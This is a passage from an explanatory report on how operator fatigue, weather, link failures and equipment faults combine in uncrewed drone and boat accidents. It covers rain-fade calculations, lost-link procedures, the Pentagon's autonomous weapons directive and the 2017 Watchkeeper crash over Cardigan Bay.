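Nobody has shown that fatigue played a part. The British summary does not list it among the contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, although the aircraft was lost at 2:48 a.m., during the hours when the body clock most strongly promotes sleep. The general who asked for Hawley's study did see alertness as a problem, describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More rest would have made crews more alert for that minute, but it would not have changed their codes, training or screen.

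Friendly fire of this kind happened again after the Patriot incidents, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. A mixture of local and systemic problems contributed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### The Baltimore collision

The Patriot crews trusted a function that was switched on, whereas the Baltimore collision of August 2024 happened with collision avoidance switched off. According to the US Coast Guard's findings of January 2026, the testers had disabled it for a trial, and a reduced crew of observers did not stay attentive.

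With collision avoidance off, the observers went from being a backup to being the main protection against a collision, and there were fewer of them than usual. Yet watching a vessel steer itself feels much the same whether or not the software can avoid other traffic. A test plan that removes an automatic safeguard therefore needs to add people, or at least give the observers a task that keeps them watching the water.

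An observer's attention may lapse because of the vigilance decrement, a phone or a conversation, so inattention alone does not prove fatigue. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports a collision between US Navy drone boats during tests in 2025.

### Losing the picture when control changes hands

Drones that fly for a day or more must be handed from one crew to the next, and often from one control station to another. The incoming operator sees the same display as the outgoing one but doesn't know what happened earlier, such as which warning has been flickering for an hour. They may believe everything is normal and act on that belief.

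*Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) reviews evidence on handovers of control, most of it from air traffic control. In a 1959 experiment, controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. The drop was about half as large if they had first worked in parallel with the outgoing controller or had watched and listened in. A later study of real errors found that nearly half occurred in the first 30 minutes of a controller's turn. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how long turns lasted, since half the errors would fall in that period if they were spread evenly over a one-hour turn. Predator accidents caused by operator error also clustered fairly early in the duty period.

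Shorter turns leave operators less fatigued but require more handovers. Army drone operators told researchers that they preferred working longer turns because it helped them keep a better sense of the tactical situation. Tvaryanas suggests handing over after six to ten hours.

Handovers also happen when one of the two operators is most tired. The outgoing operator may forget to mention something, and an incoming one who has just woken for a night shift may not take in what they are told. In 2006 Tvaryanas found no studies specifically on handovers in uncrewed aircraft, let alone with tired crews, and the air traffic figures do not separate the effects of fatigue from those of unfamiliarity.

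Control can also move between two consoles in the same room. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, at about 3:50 a.m. Its control station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigation board, the same lever had different functions on each. On the console flying the aircraft, the lever's middle position shut off the fuel. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually in the middle position.

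When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he did not consult the checklist, which told him to match the levers first, and later said he was in a "hurry". The lever was still in the middle, so switching consoles cut off the fuel and the engine stopped. A crew flying a similar aircraft for the US Coast Guard had made the same mistake in 2004 but restarted the engine.

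The NTSB listed the pilot's failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause and did not mention fatigue. Its letter also describes a proposed design change that would block the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match, a safeguard that would work equally well whether or not the pilot was tired.

### Missed and misleading alarms

The Nogales pilot could have saved the aircraft if he had understood what was wrong. He saw that it was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's main display was not showing engine data. A second screen listed faults without ranking them by urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. A technician heard the tone and assumed it meant a lost satellite connection.

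The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. He commanded the aircraft to fly its lost-link route, which was a sensible response to a communications problem but did not restart the engine. The aircraft was running on its battery and had already shut down its satellite link to save power. It then glided below the ground antenna's line of sight, where no restart command could reach it, and hit the ground within 100 yards of a house.

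An indication can also be false. In a 2014 Watchkeeper crash, turbulence led the aircraft's computer to register a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air, the opposite of the 2018 error. The software pushed the nose down, as it would after a real landing, and the drone dived into the ground. The display showed a landing. The crew learned of the crash only from a call on the control tower's radio frequency, according to FlightGlobal. Even an alert operator had little chance of noticing the error, because the display and the aircraft relied on the same wrong signal.

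The reaction tests used in fatigue research cover only part of this problem because they involve one signal with one correct answer. They do not measure how well a tired person can work out which of a dozen faults a shared tone indicates, which was the difficulty at Nogales.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several vehicles. A common estimate of the limit is called fan-out:

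fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a vehicle can run for 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it runs alone, for a total of six. If a tired operator needs 3 minutes, the total falls to about four.

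The formula assumes that vehicles need help one at a time. Six vehicles at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle, leaving the operator no time to rest or handle early requests. In practice, vehicles need help at irregular times. If three request it at once, the last waits 4 minutes with a fresh operator and 6 with a tired one.

Queueing theory gives the average wait. The figures below assume that both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that the operator handles one vehicle at a time.

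| Vehicles | Average interaction time | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 minutes | 81% | 2.8 minutes |
| 6 | 3 minutes | 93% | 6.4 minutes |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 76% | 2.8 minutes |

If an operator takes 50% longer to handle each vehicle, the average time a vehicle waits for attention more than doubles. Removing two vehicles returns the wait to its original length. These are averages, and a drone heading for a ridge may need attention in less than three minutes.

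Analysts can correct the fan-out formula by adding waiting time to interaction time, which lowers the result for a fresh operator to 3.5 vehicles if a typical wait is 2 minutes. The corrected formula still assumes that the vehicles' problems are unrelated, but a storm or a jammer can make every vehicle need attention at once and also shorten neglect time. The formula also leaves out mistakes and the time an operator needs to recall what each vehicle was doing.

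The number of missiles or aircraft one person can manage depends on the task. In studies that Tvaryanas reviewed, operators could redirect 8 to 12 missiles in flight but did worse with 16, while air traffic controllers' awareness fell sharply beyond 8 to 10 aircraft. Those tasks mostly involved monitoring or setting new goals, whereas searching for targets with a camera could degrade an operator's control of even one drone. A Predator station designed for one pilot and four sensor operators to fly four aircraft needed a second pilot when tasks changed quickly.

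Giving each operator fewer vehicles does not remove the risk from fatigue, because an operator with too little to do gets bored. Tvaryanas suggests passing a vehicle to a less busy colleague when the workload climbs. The colleague then has to take over an aircraft already in difficulty, and their performance is likely to be worst in the first few minutes.

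## How weather and equipment faults cut the control link

An operator can't help a vehicle that no longer receives commands, even with time to spare. Rain, a badly aimed antenna, a crashed computer or a failed satellite network can interrupt the control link, and the crew may see the same frozen picture whatever the cause. Engineers can calculate the effect of rain fairly well, but equipment and network faults are harder to predict, and several occurred during recent US Navy trials.

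### Line-of-sight and satellite links

A line-of-sight link runs directly between an antenna on the ground and one on the vehicle. The curve of the earth limits its reach. A common approximation for the greatest distance in kilometres is

d = 4.12 (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna 10 metres up, a drone at 5,000 metres stays in view for about 300 kilometres, but at 500 metres for only about 105. Hills shorten both distances. A drone that loses height for some other reason can therefore lose its link as well, as the one near Nogales did.

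A satellite link can reach beyond the horizon. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a ground antenna can keep pointing in the same direction. SpaceX's Starlink network instead uses thousands of satellites in low orbit. They are much closer, which shortens the delay, but each terminal has to keep switching from one satellite to the next.

Both kinds of link need some signal strength to spare. Link margin is the amount by which the received signal exceeds the weakest signal the receiver can reliably decode. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), a scale on which 3 dB is a factor of about two and 10 dB is a factor of ten. Because decibels turn multiplication into addition, the calculation is a simple sum:

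margin = transmitter power + antenna gains − losses along the way − minimum signal needed

Distance causes most of the signal loss, and doubling the distance weakens the signal by 6 dB. A line-of-sight link with 8 dB to spare at 100 kilometres has 2 dB at 200 kilometres and none at about 250, even if the drone is still above the horizon.

The crew may not notice the link margin shrinking, because a digital picture usually stays sharp until the margin is almost gone, then breaks up over the last decibel or two. Some radios lower their data rate as the signal weakens, which keeps commands flowing but makes the video coarser. A signal strength reading gives earlier warning than the picture if the crew monitors it.

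### Rain fade

Raindrops absorb and scatter radio waves, and engineers call the resulting loss of signal rain fade. At the frequencies drones use, the loss is greater at higher frequencies. The standard formula for the loss in decibels per kilometre is

γ = kR^α

where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. The values of k and α depend on the signal's frequency and polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, publishes them in tables. To find the total loss, an engineer multiplies γ by the effective path length. This is the distance through perfectly even rain that would weaken the signal as much as the real, patchy rain does.

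Many satellite links send signals up to the satellite at around 14 GHz. For a horizontally polarised signal at that frequency, k is about 0.0374 and α is about 1.14. Suppose the effective path is 4 kilometres and the link has 8 dB of margin.

Steady rain of 5 mm per hour weakens the signal by 0.0374 × 5^1.14, or about 0.23 dB per kilometre, which adds up to 0.9 dB over 4 kilometres. The link still has about 7 dB of margin, so the crew probably notices nothing.

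A downpour of 50 mm per hour causes a loss of 3.23 dB per kilometre (50^1.14 is about 86.5), or 12.9 dB over the whole path. This exceeds the margin by almost 5 dB, so the link breaks. It would break at about 33 mm per hour. Ten times as much rain causes about fourteen times the loss in decibels.

Using the same path length for both cases is a simplification, because very heavy rain tends to fall in small patches. The downpour would still break this link on any effective path longer than about 2.5 kilometres. Real links also break somewhat sooner than the formula predicts, because rain emits a little radio noise, which makes a weak signal harder to decode, and a film of water on the antenna adds to the loss.

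Frequency makes a large difference. The table uses the ITU's values for horizontal polarisation and the same 4-kilometre path.

| Frequency | Loss at 5 mm per hour | Loss at 50 mm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GHz | 0.01 dB | 0.7 dB |
| 14 GHz | 0.9 dB | 12.9 dB |
| 30 GHz | 4.4 dB | 39 dB |

Some large drones use frequencies near 5 GHz for their line-of-sight links. These signals travel close to the ground, so they may pass through much more than 4 kilometres of rain, but even 20 kilometres of the downpour would weaken them by only 3.3 dB. A crew that loses its satellite link in a storm may therefore still reach the drone by line of sight if the drone is close enough.

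Rain that cuts a drone's satellite link often falls at the ground antenna, far from the drone. An aircraft cruising above the clouds has clear sky between itself and the satellite, but the antenna may be under a storm. The antenna may also be far from the crew, who can lose contact in dry weather because of a cloudburst in another country. A crew that checks only the weather along the drone's route would miss that storm. Cloudbursts seldom last long, so the link often returns without any repair.

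### Ice, wind, fog and rough seas

Other kinds of weather mostly harm the vehicle or its sensors, although some affect the link too.

| Weather | Effect on the link | Effect on the vehicle or its sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Icing | Wet snow or slush on an antenna weakens the signal; dry ice has little effect | Ice adds weight, reduces lift and can block the airspeed probe |
| Wind | Gusts can push a dish antenna off target | Headwinds use up fuel; gusts make landing harder |
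| Fog | Almost none at the usual radio frequencies | Fog hides the ground from daylight cameras and often from infrared ones |
| Rough sea | Waves block low antennas, and rolling swings them away from the satellite | Waves can damage or swamp a boat; spray covers cameras, and echoes from waves clutter the radar |

Ice is especially hard for a remote crew to detect. A pilot on board might see it on the wing or feel the aircraft shake, but a remote operator may see only that the engine needs more power to hold the same speed. If the link drops then, the autopilot may keep holding altitude until the wing can no longer support the aircraft. An investigator would find that the aircraft lost its link and then crashed, although the ice would have brought it down anyway.

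Wind can break a satellite link because the antenna's beam is narrow. A dish 1.2 metres across has a beam about 1.25 degrees wide at 14 GHz. If a gust turns the dish one degree away from the satellite, the signal falls by nearly 8 dB, about as much as the whole margin in the rain example. Dishes on ships and aircraft need motors to correct their aim continuously, and the motors can fail or reach the end of their travel.

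Fog can block an aircraft's camera while hardly affecting the control link. Even thick fog weakens a 14 GHz signal by less than a tenth of a decibel per kilometre, so the operator still has full control when the camera shows only grey. Infrared cameras work better in smoke and darkness than in fog, because fog droplets are large enough to scatter infrared light. The danger is that the operator will act on what the camera showed before the fog came in.

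Small boats have trouble with line-of-sight links even in calm water because their antennas are so low. A boat's antenna 2 metres above the water and a shore antenna at 30 metres can connect when they are up to about 28 kilometres apart. In a heavy swell, the boat drops into the troughs between waves, and the link may come and go every few seconds. These gaps may be too short to trigger the boat's lost-link response, but they can still spoil video and delay a stop command.

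### Equipment faults that look the same to the crew

A control station can crash while the radio signal is good. The picture freezes, the vehicle stops responding, and the crew may assume the link has failed. Restarting the software takes time, and a second console may have the same fault.

Either end of the link can lose electrical power. A generator failure on the ground may stop the computers, the transmitter or just the motors that aim the dish. An aircraft running on its battery may switch off its satellite terminal, as the one near Nogales did, and the lost link is then a symptom of a more urgent fault. A crew that treats the lost link as a communications problem may wait for the signal to return while the battery drains.

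Antenna masking occurs when a solid object, such as a hill, a ship's mast or part of the vehicle itself, comes between the antenna and the station or satellite. When an aircraft banks, its own wing or fuselage can block the signal, which usually returns once the aircraft levels out. If the aircraft is circling and the picture breaks up at the same point in each circuit, masking is a better explanation than weather.

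Wrong settings often show up just after someone changes the equipment's configuration. A crew may select the wrong frequency, load an expired encryption key or aim the dish at a neighbouring satellite. Sometimes the signal-strength reading looks normal even though the receiver cannot decode the commands. Tired people make small slips like these, although nobody seems to have measured how often crews cut their own links this way.

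A link can also fail in only one direction. If the return signal stops, the crew's screen goes blank, but the vehicle still receives commands, so it continues with its last instructions and does not start its lost-link response. Some crews can then switch off their transmitter on purpose, which makes the vehicle follow its lost-link plan and lets them know what it should be doing. If the command signal stops, the crew may still see live video while the aircraft turns away on its own and does not respond to their commands.

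### When the network itself goes down

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage cut communications with two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats during a test off California. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters article based partly on internal Navy documents, reports that the boats were left bobbing in the water and operations stopped for almost an hour. The outage would have disconnected even a boat with no faults of its own, and a spare terminal for the same network would not have helped.

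In Navy tests in California that April, Starlink had already had trouble maintaining a solid connection because controlling several boats and aerial drones at once used so much data. The Navy's safety report also described problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Intermittent dropouts disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, and Jeans found no clear cause in the documents.

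The April problem was a lack of capacity, which link margin does not measure. Suppose a connection can carry 20 megabits per second and each vehicle sends 3 megabits per second of video and status data. Six vehicles fit, but a seventh raises the total to 21, so some data is delayed or lost even under a clear sky with a strong signal. Unless the system gives commands priority over video, a stop command may be delayed too, and testing one vehicle at a time would not reveal the problem.

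Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable if the alternative is a slower, more expensive link with gaps in its coverage. But the harm from an outage depends on what the vehicles are doing. An hour adrift on a test range is a nuisance, but in a busy strait or within reach of an enemy, the Navy could lose the boats. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems". Any backups the boats had in August did not keep the test going, and the April report shows that a second supplier's equipment may bring its own faults.

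A network's rules can also cut off vehicles. In October 2026, Ukrainian troops under the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions near Huliaipole after new connectivity restrictions, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). A terminal that works on the ground but loses its connection as the drone speeds up would look much like one with a loose cable or badly mounted antenna. A crew unaware of the restriction could spend hours looking for a fault in its equipment.

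The same day, PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026) reported that Starshield, a Pentagon-funded satellite network that SpaceX operates, was not working at full capacity, which hampered communications within the Ukrainian military. When headquarters and drone crews rely on the same network, a disruption can prevent a crew from asking headquarters whether the fault is on the crew's end.

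The pattern of a failure can help the crew find its cause. If every vehicle drops out together, the cause is probably the station or the network. If the signal fades over several minutes as a storm passes over the ground antenna, that suggests rain is the cause. Crews also have to rule out jamming, in which an enemy drowns out the signal with radio noise. A sharp rise in noise while the receiver's other readings stay normal suggests a jammer, but interference from a friendly transmitter can look the same. These signs narrow down the possible causes but don't confirm one, and crews can use them only if their instruments show signal and noise separately.

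### What the vehicle does after the link drops

So that the vehicle can detect a lost link, many systems send it a short message at regular intervals, even when the operator is idle. When these messages stop, the vehicle's computer starts a timer and keeps following its last instructions until the timer runs out.

If that timer is too short, the aircraft heads home every time a steep turn masks the antenna, but a timer that is too long may let it continue towards high ground or out of its permitted area. A drone flying at 130 kilometres an hour covers about 1.1 kilometres in 30 seconds and 4.3 kilometres in two minutes.

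When the timer runs out, the vehicle starts the plan its crew stored earlier. An aircraft might climb first, which extends its line of sight and may restore the link at once. It then flies a pre-set route or circles at a chosen point (loitering). In US airspace, its transponder can send air traffic controllers the code 7400, which means the control link is lost. A boat can simply stop, but a one-knot current will then carry it almost two kilometres in an hour.

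While the aircraft follows its plan, it and its crew both try to reconnect. The aircraft may search for the satellite again, turn to a heading that gives its antenna a clearer view, or listen on a backup radio. The crew checks the station's power, antenna aim and settings, and calls whoever runs the network. If contact returns, the operator can usually take over again.

If the control link does not return, the aircraft flies to a place where it can land. Some can land by themselves, while others have to wait near the runway until a local crew takes control through a line-of-sight link, which may work even when the satellite link does not. An aircraft with neither option either circles until it runs out of fuel or comes down at a spot the planners chose in advance.

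### When the stored plan is wrong

A lost-link plan that is safe at take-off can become dangerous if the wind changes during the flight. For example, a drone might lose its link 300 kilometres from base, with fuel for three and a half hours and a cruising speed of 130 kilometres an hour. Its plan is to circle for an hour, in case the link returns, and then fly home. In still air the flight home takes 2.3 hours, so the drone arrives with about 12 minutes of fuel left. If a headwind of 50 kilometres an hour has developed since take-off, the flight home takes 3.75 hours, and the drone would run out of fuel even if it skipped the circling.

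Besides the fuel level changing, fog may have closed the base, or friendly artillery may have begun firing across the route. The crew needs to update the plan while the link still works, ideally before a storm arrives, but that may be when they are busiest with the mission.

A mistake in entering the plan is harder to catch because it has no effect while the operator flies by hand. Suppose a planner wants the drone to return at 3,000 metres, but the software reads the figure as feet. The drone will return at about 910 metres and hit any 1,500-metre ridge in its way. The error takes effect only after the link is lost, when the crew can no longer correct it. The same is true of a waypoint left over from an earlier mission or a coordinate with two digits swapped.

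A second person reading the plan back might notice the wrong height, as might software that compares the route with a terrain map. Neither check would catch a plan that was correct when the crew entered it but has since gone out of date. Someone has to review the plan during the flight to catch that, a secondary task that tired or overloaded people tend to drop.

### What the crew does while it waits

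During a lost link, the crew should still record the time and the aircraft's last known position, height and fuel state, then use the stored plan to estimate where it is. Air traffic controllers and nearby units need this estimate to keep other aircraft out of the way. The estimate becomes less accurate with time. If the true wind differs from the forecast by 20 kilometres an hour, a drone flying into it at a steady airspeed could be 10 kilometres from its expected position after half an hour.

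The crew can also make a link failure worse. An operator who repeatedly sends the same command may not know which copies the aircraft will receive. Changing several settings at once can hide the original fault or cut the link again just as the storm clears. Following a written checklist and making one change at a time is slower, but it leaves a record that the next crew can follow.

When the picture returns, the operator first needs to confirm that the data is live. Before taking control, they also need to find out which mode the aircraft is in, check its fuel and height, and make sure that the station's controls match the aircraft's current settings. If the outage spans a shift change, the incoming operator may take over an aircraft that neither crew has seen for an hour.

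### What an armed system may do without a link

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the system would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore finish an attack on a vehicle its operator had chosen, but it could not choose another to attack.

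The 2023 version, which replaced the earlier text, omits this sentence and leaves the general rule that a weapon unable to keep within the time and area its operator intended must break off or get further input. Without a link, such a weapon cannot get that input, so it must break off. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area is new, since the 2012 text limited only time.

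The removal of the 2012 rule on lost communications may matter less than it seems. Under the Department of Defense's current definitions, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops would have an autonomous mode. The 2023 text generally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for certain defensive uses and a waiver for urgent military need. The 2012 text had much the same effect, because its rule on lost communications was part of the description of weapons that could skip the senior review.

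The two rules still differ in what designers have to prove. The old rule explicitly covered communications failures, so a test team had to show how the weapon behaved during one. The present definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intent, and nobody intends a weapon to pick a new target because of a software fault. The general requirements for realistic testing should cover this case, and a careful team would test it. But the directive now requires those tests to "provide sufficient confidence" in good behaviour, where it once required them to "ensure" it. Both Scharre and Human Rights Watch (2023) consider this a weakening.

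The 2023 revision also widened an exception to senior review. The old text exempted an operator-supervised weapon defending a base or vehicle only if people were present there. Scharre points out that those people could have switched it off by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and some that sit away from the base they protect. These weapons are allowed to fire only at equipment, such as missiles, aircraft and boats, and not at people. Their supervisors may have no way to stop them except through the control link.

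Since operators must be able to stop such a weapon even after a communications failure, the Department of Defense seems to require either a second link or a weapon that stops firing automatically when it loses contact, but the directive does not specify which. The choice is hard when an uncrewed boat loses its link under missile attack. If its gun stops, the boat may be sunk, but if the gun keeps firing, nobody can stop it from shooting at a friendly aircraft that flies into range.

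## How fatigue, weather and malfunction combine in an accident

Two events are dependent if one makes the other more likely. For example, a boat under missile attack is more likely to lose its control link, because the attacker has good reason to jam its radio. Worn bearings in two drones on different continents are independent for practical purposes. But if one tired mechanic serviced both drones on the same night, the faults may be dependent even though the aircraft are not physically connected.

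Dependence between failures sometimes helps, as when a lost-link alarm wakes a drowsy crew. More often it weakens protection, because designers tend to assume that safeguards fail independently.

### One storm, several failures

Suppose a storm reaches a squadron's ground antenna an hour before the end of a shift. Rain fade breaks up the satellite link, and the crew spends the hour handling dropouts and revising the lost-link plan. The storm also closes the runway, so the drone has to stay in the air. The pilot stays on because he does not want to hand over an aircraft with a failing link. When the rain stops, the link recovers, but the pilot has worked ten hours instead of eight and still has to land the drone.

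A storm can be a common cause, a single event behind several failures. It can disrupt a drone's link to its pilot and also tire the pilot. The link recovers within minutes of the rain stopping, while the pilot stays tired until the next sleep. If the drone crashes on landing after the storm has cleared, an investigator who checks only the weather at that moment will miss the storm's role.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan as an example. The 2011 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started as planned. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. The plant could cope with a power cut or a flood alone, but the earthquake caused both.

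Failures can also have a common cause in shared software. If every weapon of a type runs the same program, a situation that causes one to fail may cause all of them to fail, so a second weapon of that type is a poor check on the first.

### A fault that looks like a dropout

One failure can also hide another. For example, a crew's video might have frozen for a few seconds about thirty times that week, each time because of a weak signal. When it freezes again, they wait. This time the station's software has crashed, and the drone is flying towards high ground, following its last instructions. A minute passes before anyone checks the signal-strength reading, which has been normal throughout.

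Waiting was a reasonable habit, since it had worked thirty times. Fatigue makes the habit harder to break, because tired people check less. The technician at Nogales made a similar mistake when he thought a general fault tone meant a lost satellite connection, although nobody has shown that he was tired.

### When the backup is a tired operator

Many systems rely on an operator to take over when the automation fails. If failures are rare, the operator may have spent hours watching an uneventful screen before one occurs. They then have to work out what went wrong and act quickly, so their workload goes from too low to too high within seconds. As automation becomes more reliable, operators also get less practice at handling failures.

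The automation is also more likely to disengage in difficult conditions, such as turbulence or conflicting sensor readings, so the operator tends to take over when the system is hardest to control. Scharre argues that the harm a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. Fatigue lengthens that time even when the operator eventually makes the right decision.

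### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that designers can't foresee every harmful combination in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators may not expect or see, which lets small failures combine. Tight coupling lets those failures spread before anyone understands them. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

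Scharre's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag on other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then opened correctly but stuck open, and its indicator failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

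Scharre argues that engineers cannot test every interaction between a complex weapon, its crew and its surroundings, and that a very unlikely combination will probably occur if armed forces use the weapon often enough. He adds that in war, an opponent looks for such combinations and keeps its own systems secret.

UNIDIR adds that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. Every backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system, and people may take more risks because they trust it. A new precaution helped cause the second Patriot shootdown, for example.

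Scharre and UNIDIR differ on how far a human operator solves the problem. Scharre wants to keep people in control of engagements because they can stop a failing weapon before it repeats its mistake. He points out that the Patriot crews could halt their system after each shootdown, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have gone on firing at friendly aircraft. UNIDIR considers human-machine teams insufficient on their own, since the human may not understand what the machine is doing. Fatigue strengthens UNIDIR's objection, because Scharre's argument works only if the operator is alert enough to notice the first mistake, which may already have killed someone.

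### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organisations run dangerous technology with fewer accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest. Researchers who study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants call them high-reliability organisations. UNIDIR reproduces the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of this school with Perrow's. In the high-reliability view, good organisation can prevent accidents if leaders put safety first, let people close to a problem respond to it, train continually and learn from mistakes. Backups also help, because overlapping parts can make a system reliable even when the individual parts are not.

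Perrow's side replies that safety always competes with other goals. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who wants radio silence before a surprise attack and so gives up the ability to monitor an autonomous weapon or switch it off. Organisations also hide errors and report them badly, which limits what they learn. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled has conflicting requirements, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise and tight coupling requires strict central control.

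Accident counts cannot easily settle the dispute. Perrow can explain a long safe record by saying that the fatal combination has not come up yet, and his opponents can explain a single disaster by saying that the organisation fell short of their standard. The high-reliability examples also may not carry over well to autonomous weapons. A carrier crew lands aircraft repeatedly and sees at once when something goes wrong, whereas an air-defence crew may wait months for a real engagement. UNIDIR doubts that a strong safety culture among operators is enough when the weapon works largely out of their sight.

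Both sides agree that reducing ordinary failures is worthwhile. Perrow thought it would help "a great deal", but he thought some systems would still be too dangerous to run without a radical redesign. One can ask of any accident whether the organisation already had the information it needed to foresee the combination. An official inquiry answered this in detail for a British drone lost in 2017.

### A Watchkeeper over Cardigan Bay

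On 3 February 2017 a Watchkeeper operated by its manufacturer, Thales UK, crashed into the sea off west Wales during a test of its de-icing equipment. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) uses data and voice recordings from the control station to reconstruct the flight, because searchers recovered only fragments of the aircraft.

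| Local time | Event | Main factors |
|---|---|---|
| 08:15 to 10:07 | The control station still holds the plan for another drone and can't connect; then the camera fails to start properly | Settings, malfunction |
| 10:07 | The drone takes off 67 minutes late, and the crew has not asked for a new forecast | Crew, weather |
| 10:39 | An airspeed-sensor caution appears for 14 seconds; the crew continues the test | Malfunction, crew |
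| 10:50 | The wind reaches the 45-knot limit at 8,800 feet and the crew starts to descend | Weather |
| 10:56 to 11:02 | More sensor cautions appear, and the software makes its first emergency manoeuvre to avoid a stall | Malfunction |
| 11:05 to 11:15 | The drone pitches up and down about every 27 seconds and makes 33 more emergency manoeuvres | Malfunction |
| 11:11 | The software rejects all four of its airspeed pressure readings | Malfunction |
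| 11:12 | Part of the tail probably sticks | Malfunction |
| 11:15 | The drone stalls and spins into the sea | Result of the above |

The inquiry ruled out ice and concluded that moisture had very probably blocked the drone's two airspeed probes after a long flight through cloud and rain. The computer calculates speed from the difference between the pressure of oncoming air, which a probe measures, and the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. If water traps air inside the probe, the probe's reading stops changing. As the drone climbs, the outside pressure falls, so the difference grows and the drone seems to be speeding up.

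The flight software responded by reducing power or raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft and could make it climb further. When the blockage cleared for a moment, or the software discarded a bad reading, the measured speed suddenly dropped. The software then added power and lowered the nose, and the cycle began again. On the last cycle the drone was flying too slowly to stay airborne, but the measured speed was much higher, so the software did not react.

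Much of this came from one weather front. The crew needed its cold cloud for the test, but it also brought the rain that blocked the probes and a rising wind that put the crew under time pressure. The weather was not extreme. Less than 5 mm of rain fell per hour, and the drone was within its permitted weather limits, although the inquiry thought the designers might have set these too generously.

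The two probes were of different designs so that one could back up the other, but both were exposed to the same wet air. The designers had left out water traps, which are common on helicopters, because they thought it very unlikely that both probes would block at once. The inquiry found no evidence that they had studied how likely this was or what would happen next. The software also estimated airspeed without the probes, from engine speed, throttle, pitch and air density, but it used this estimate only to check the probe readings. When it had rejected all four readings, it went back to averaging them instead of using the estimate.

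Similar faults had occurred on earlier flights. In 2012 a blocked probe made another Watchkeeper pitch up and down even though its second probe was working, because the software averaged the good readings with the bad. The backup had made the aircraft less stable, which is broadly consistent with UNIDIR's argument. The designers later changed the rules for rejecting readings. In January 2016 both probes on a test flight blocked briefly at the same time. Engineers identified the blockages but looked only for cases where the software had correctly rejected a reading, and missed cases where it had not. The inquiry called multiple blockages foreseeable and listed the lack of rigorous analysis as a contributory factor.

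This supports the high-reliability side more than Perrow's. The designers had the data a year before the crash, and an organisation that investigated every anomaly would probably have found the problem. Perrow's theory still helps explain why they missed it. Thales was responsible for the whole system, but another company, Elbit, had designed the aircraft and owned the details of its airspeed software. Thales's safety documents gave an incomplete description of the rules for rejecting readings, though the inquiry found no evidence that this gap contributed to the crash.

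### The crew's part in the February loss

The first sensor caution appeared at 10:39, and the second pilot correctly read out the instruction to land as soon as possible. The caution had already cleared, so the commander treated it as temporary and carried on. The inquiry listed this decision as a contributory factor. Winds at the airfield were within landing limits at the time, and an immediate return might have saved the aircraft.

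The commander's choice reflected a habit seen in all three Watchkeeper losses that the inquiry compared. Crews typically waited to see whether a warning would clear, because so many did. By 11:03 the control station had also logged 31 cautions about the drone's two data links. The inquiry did not list a link failure among the causes, but messages like these distract crews from more important ones.

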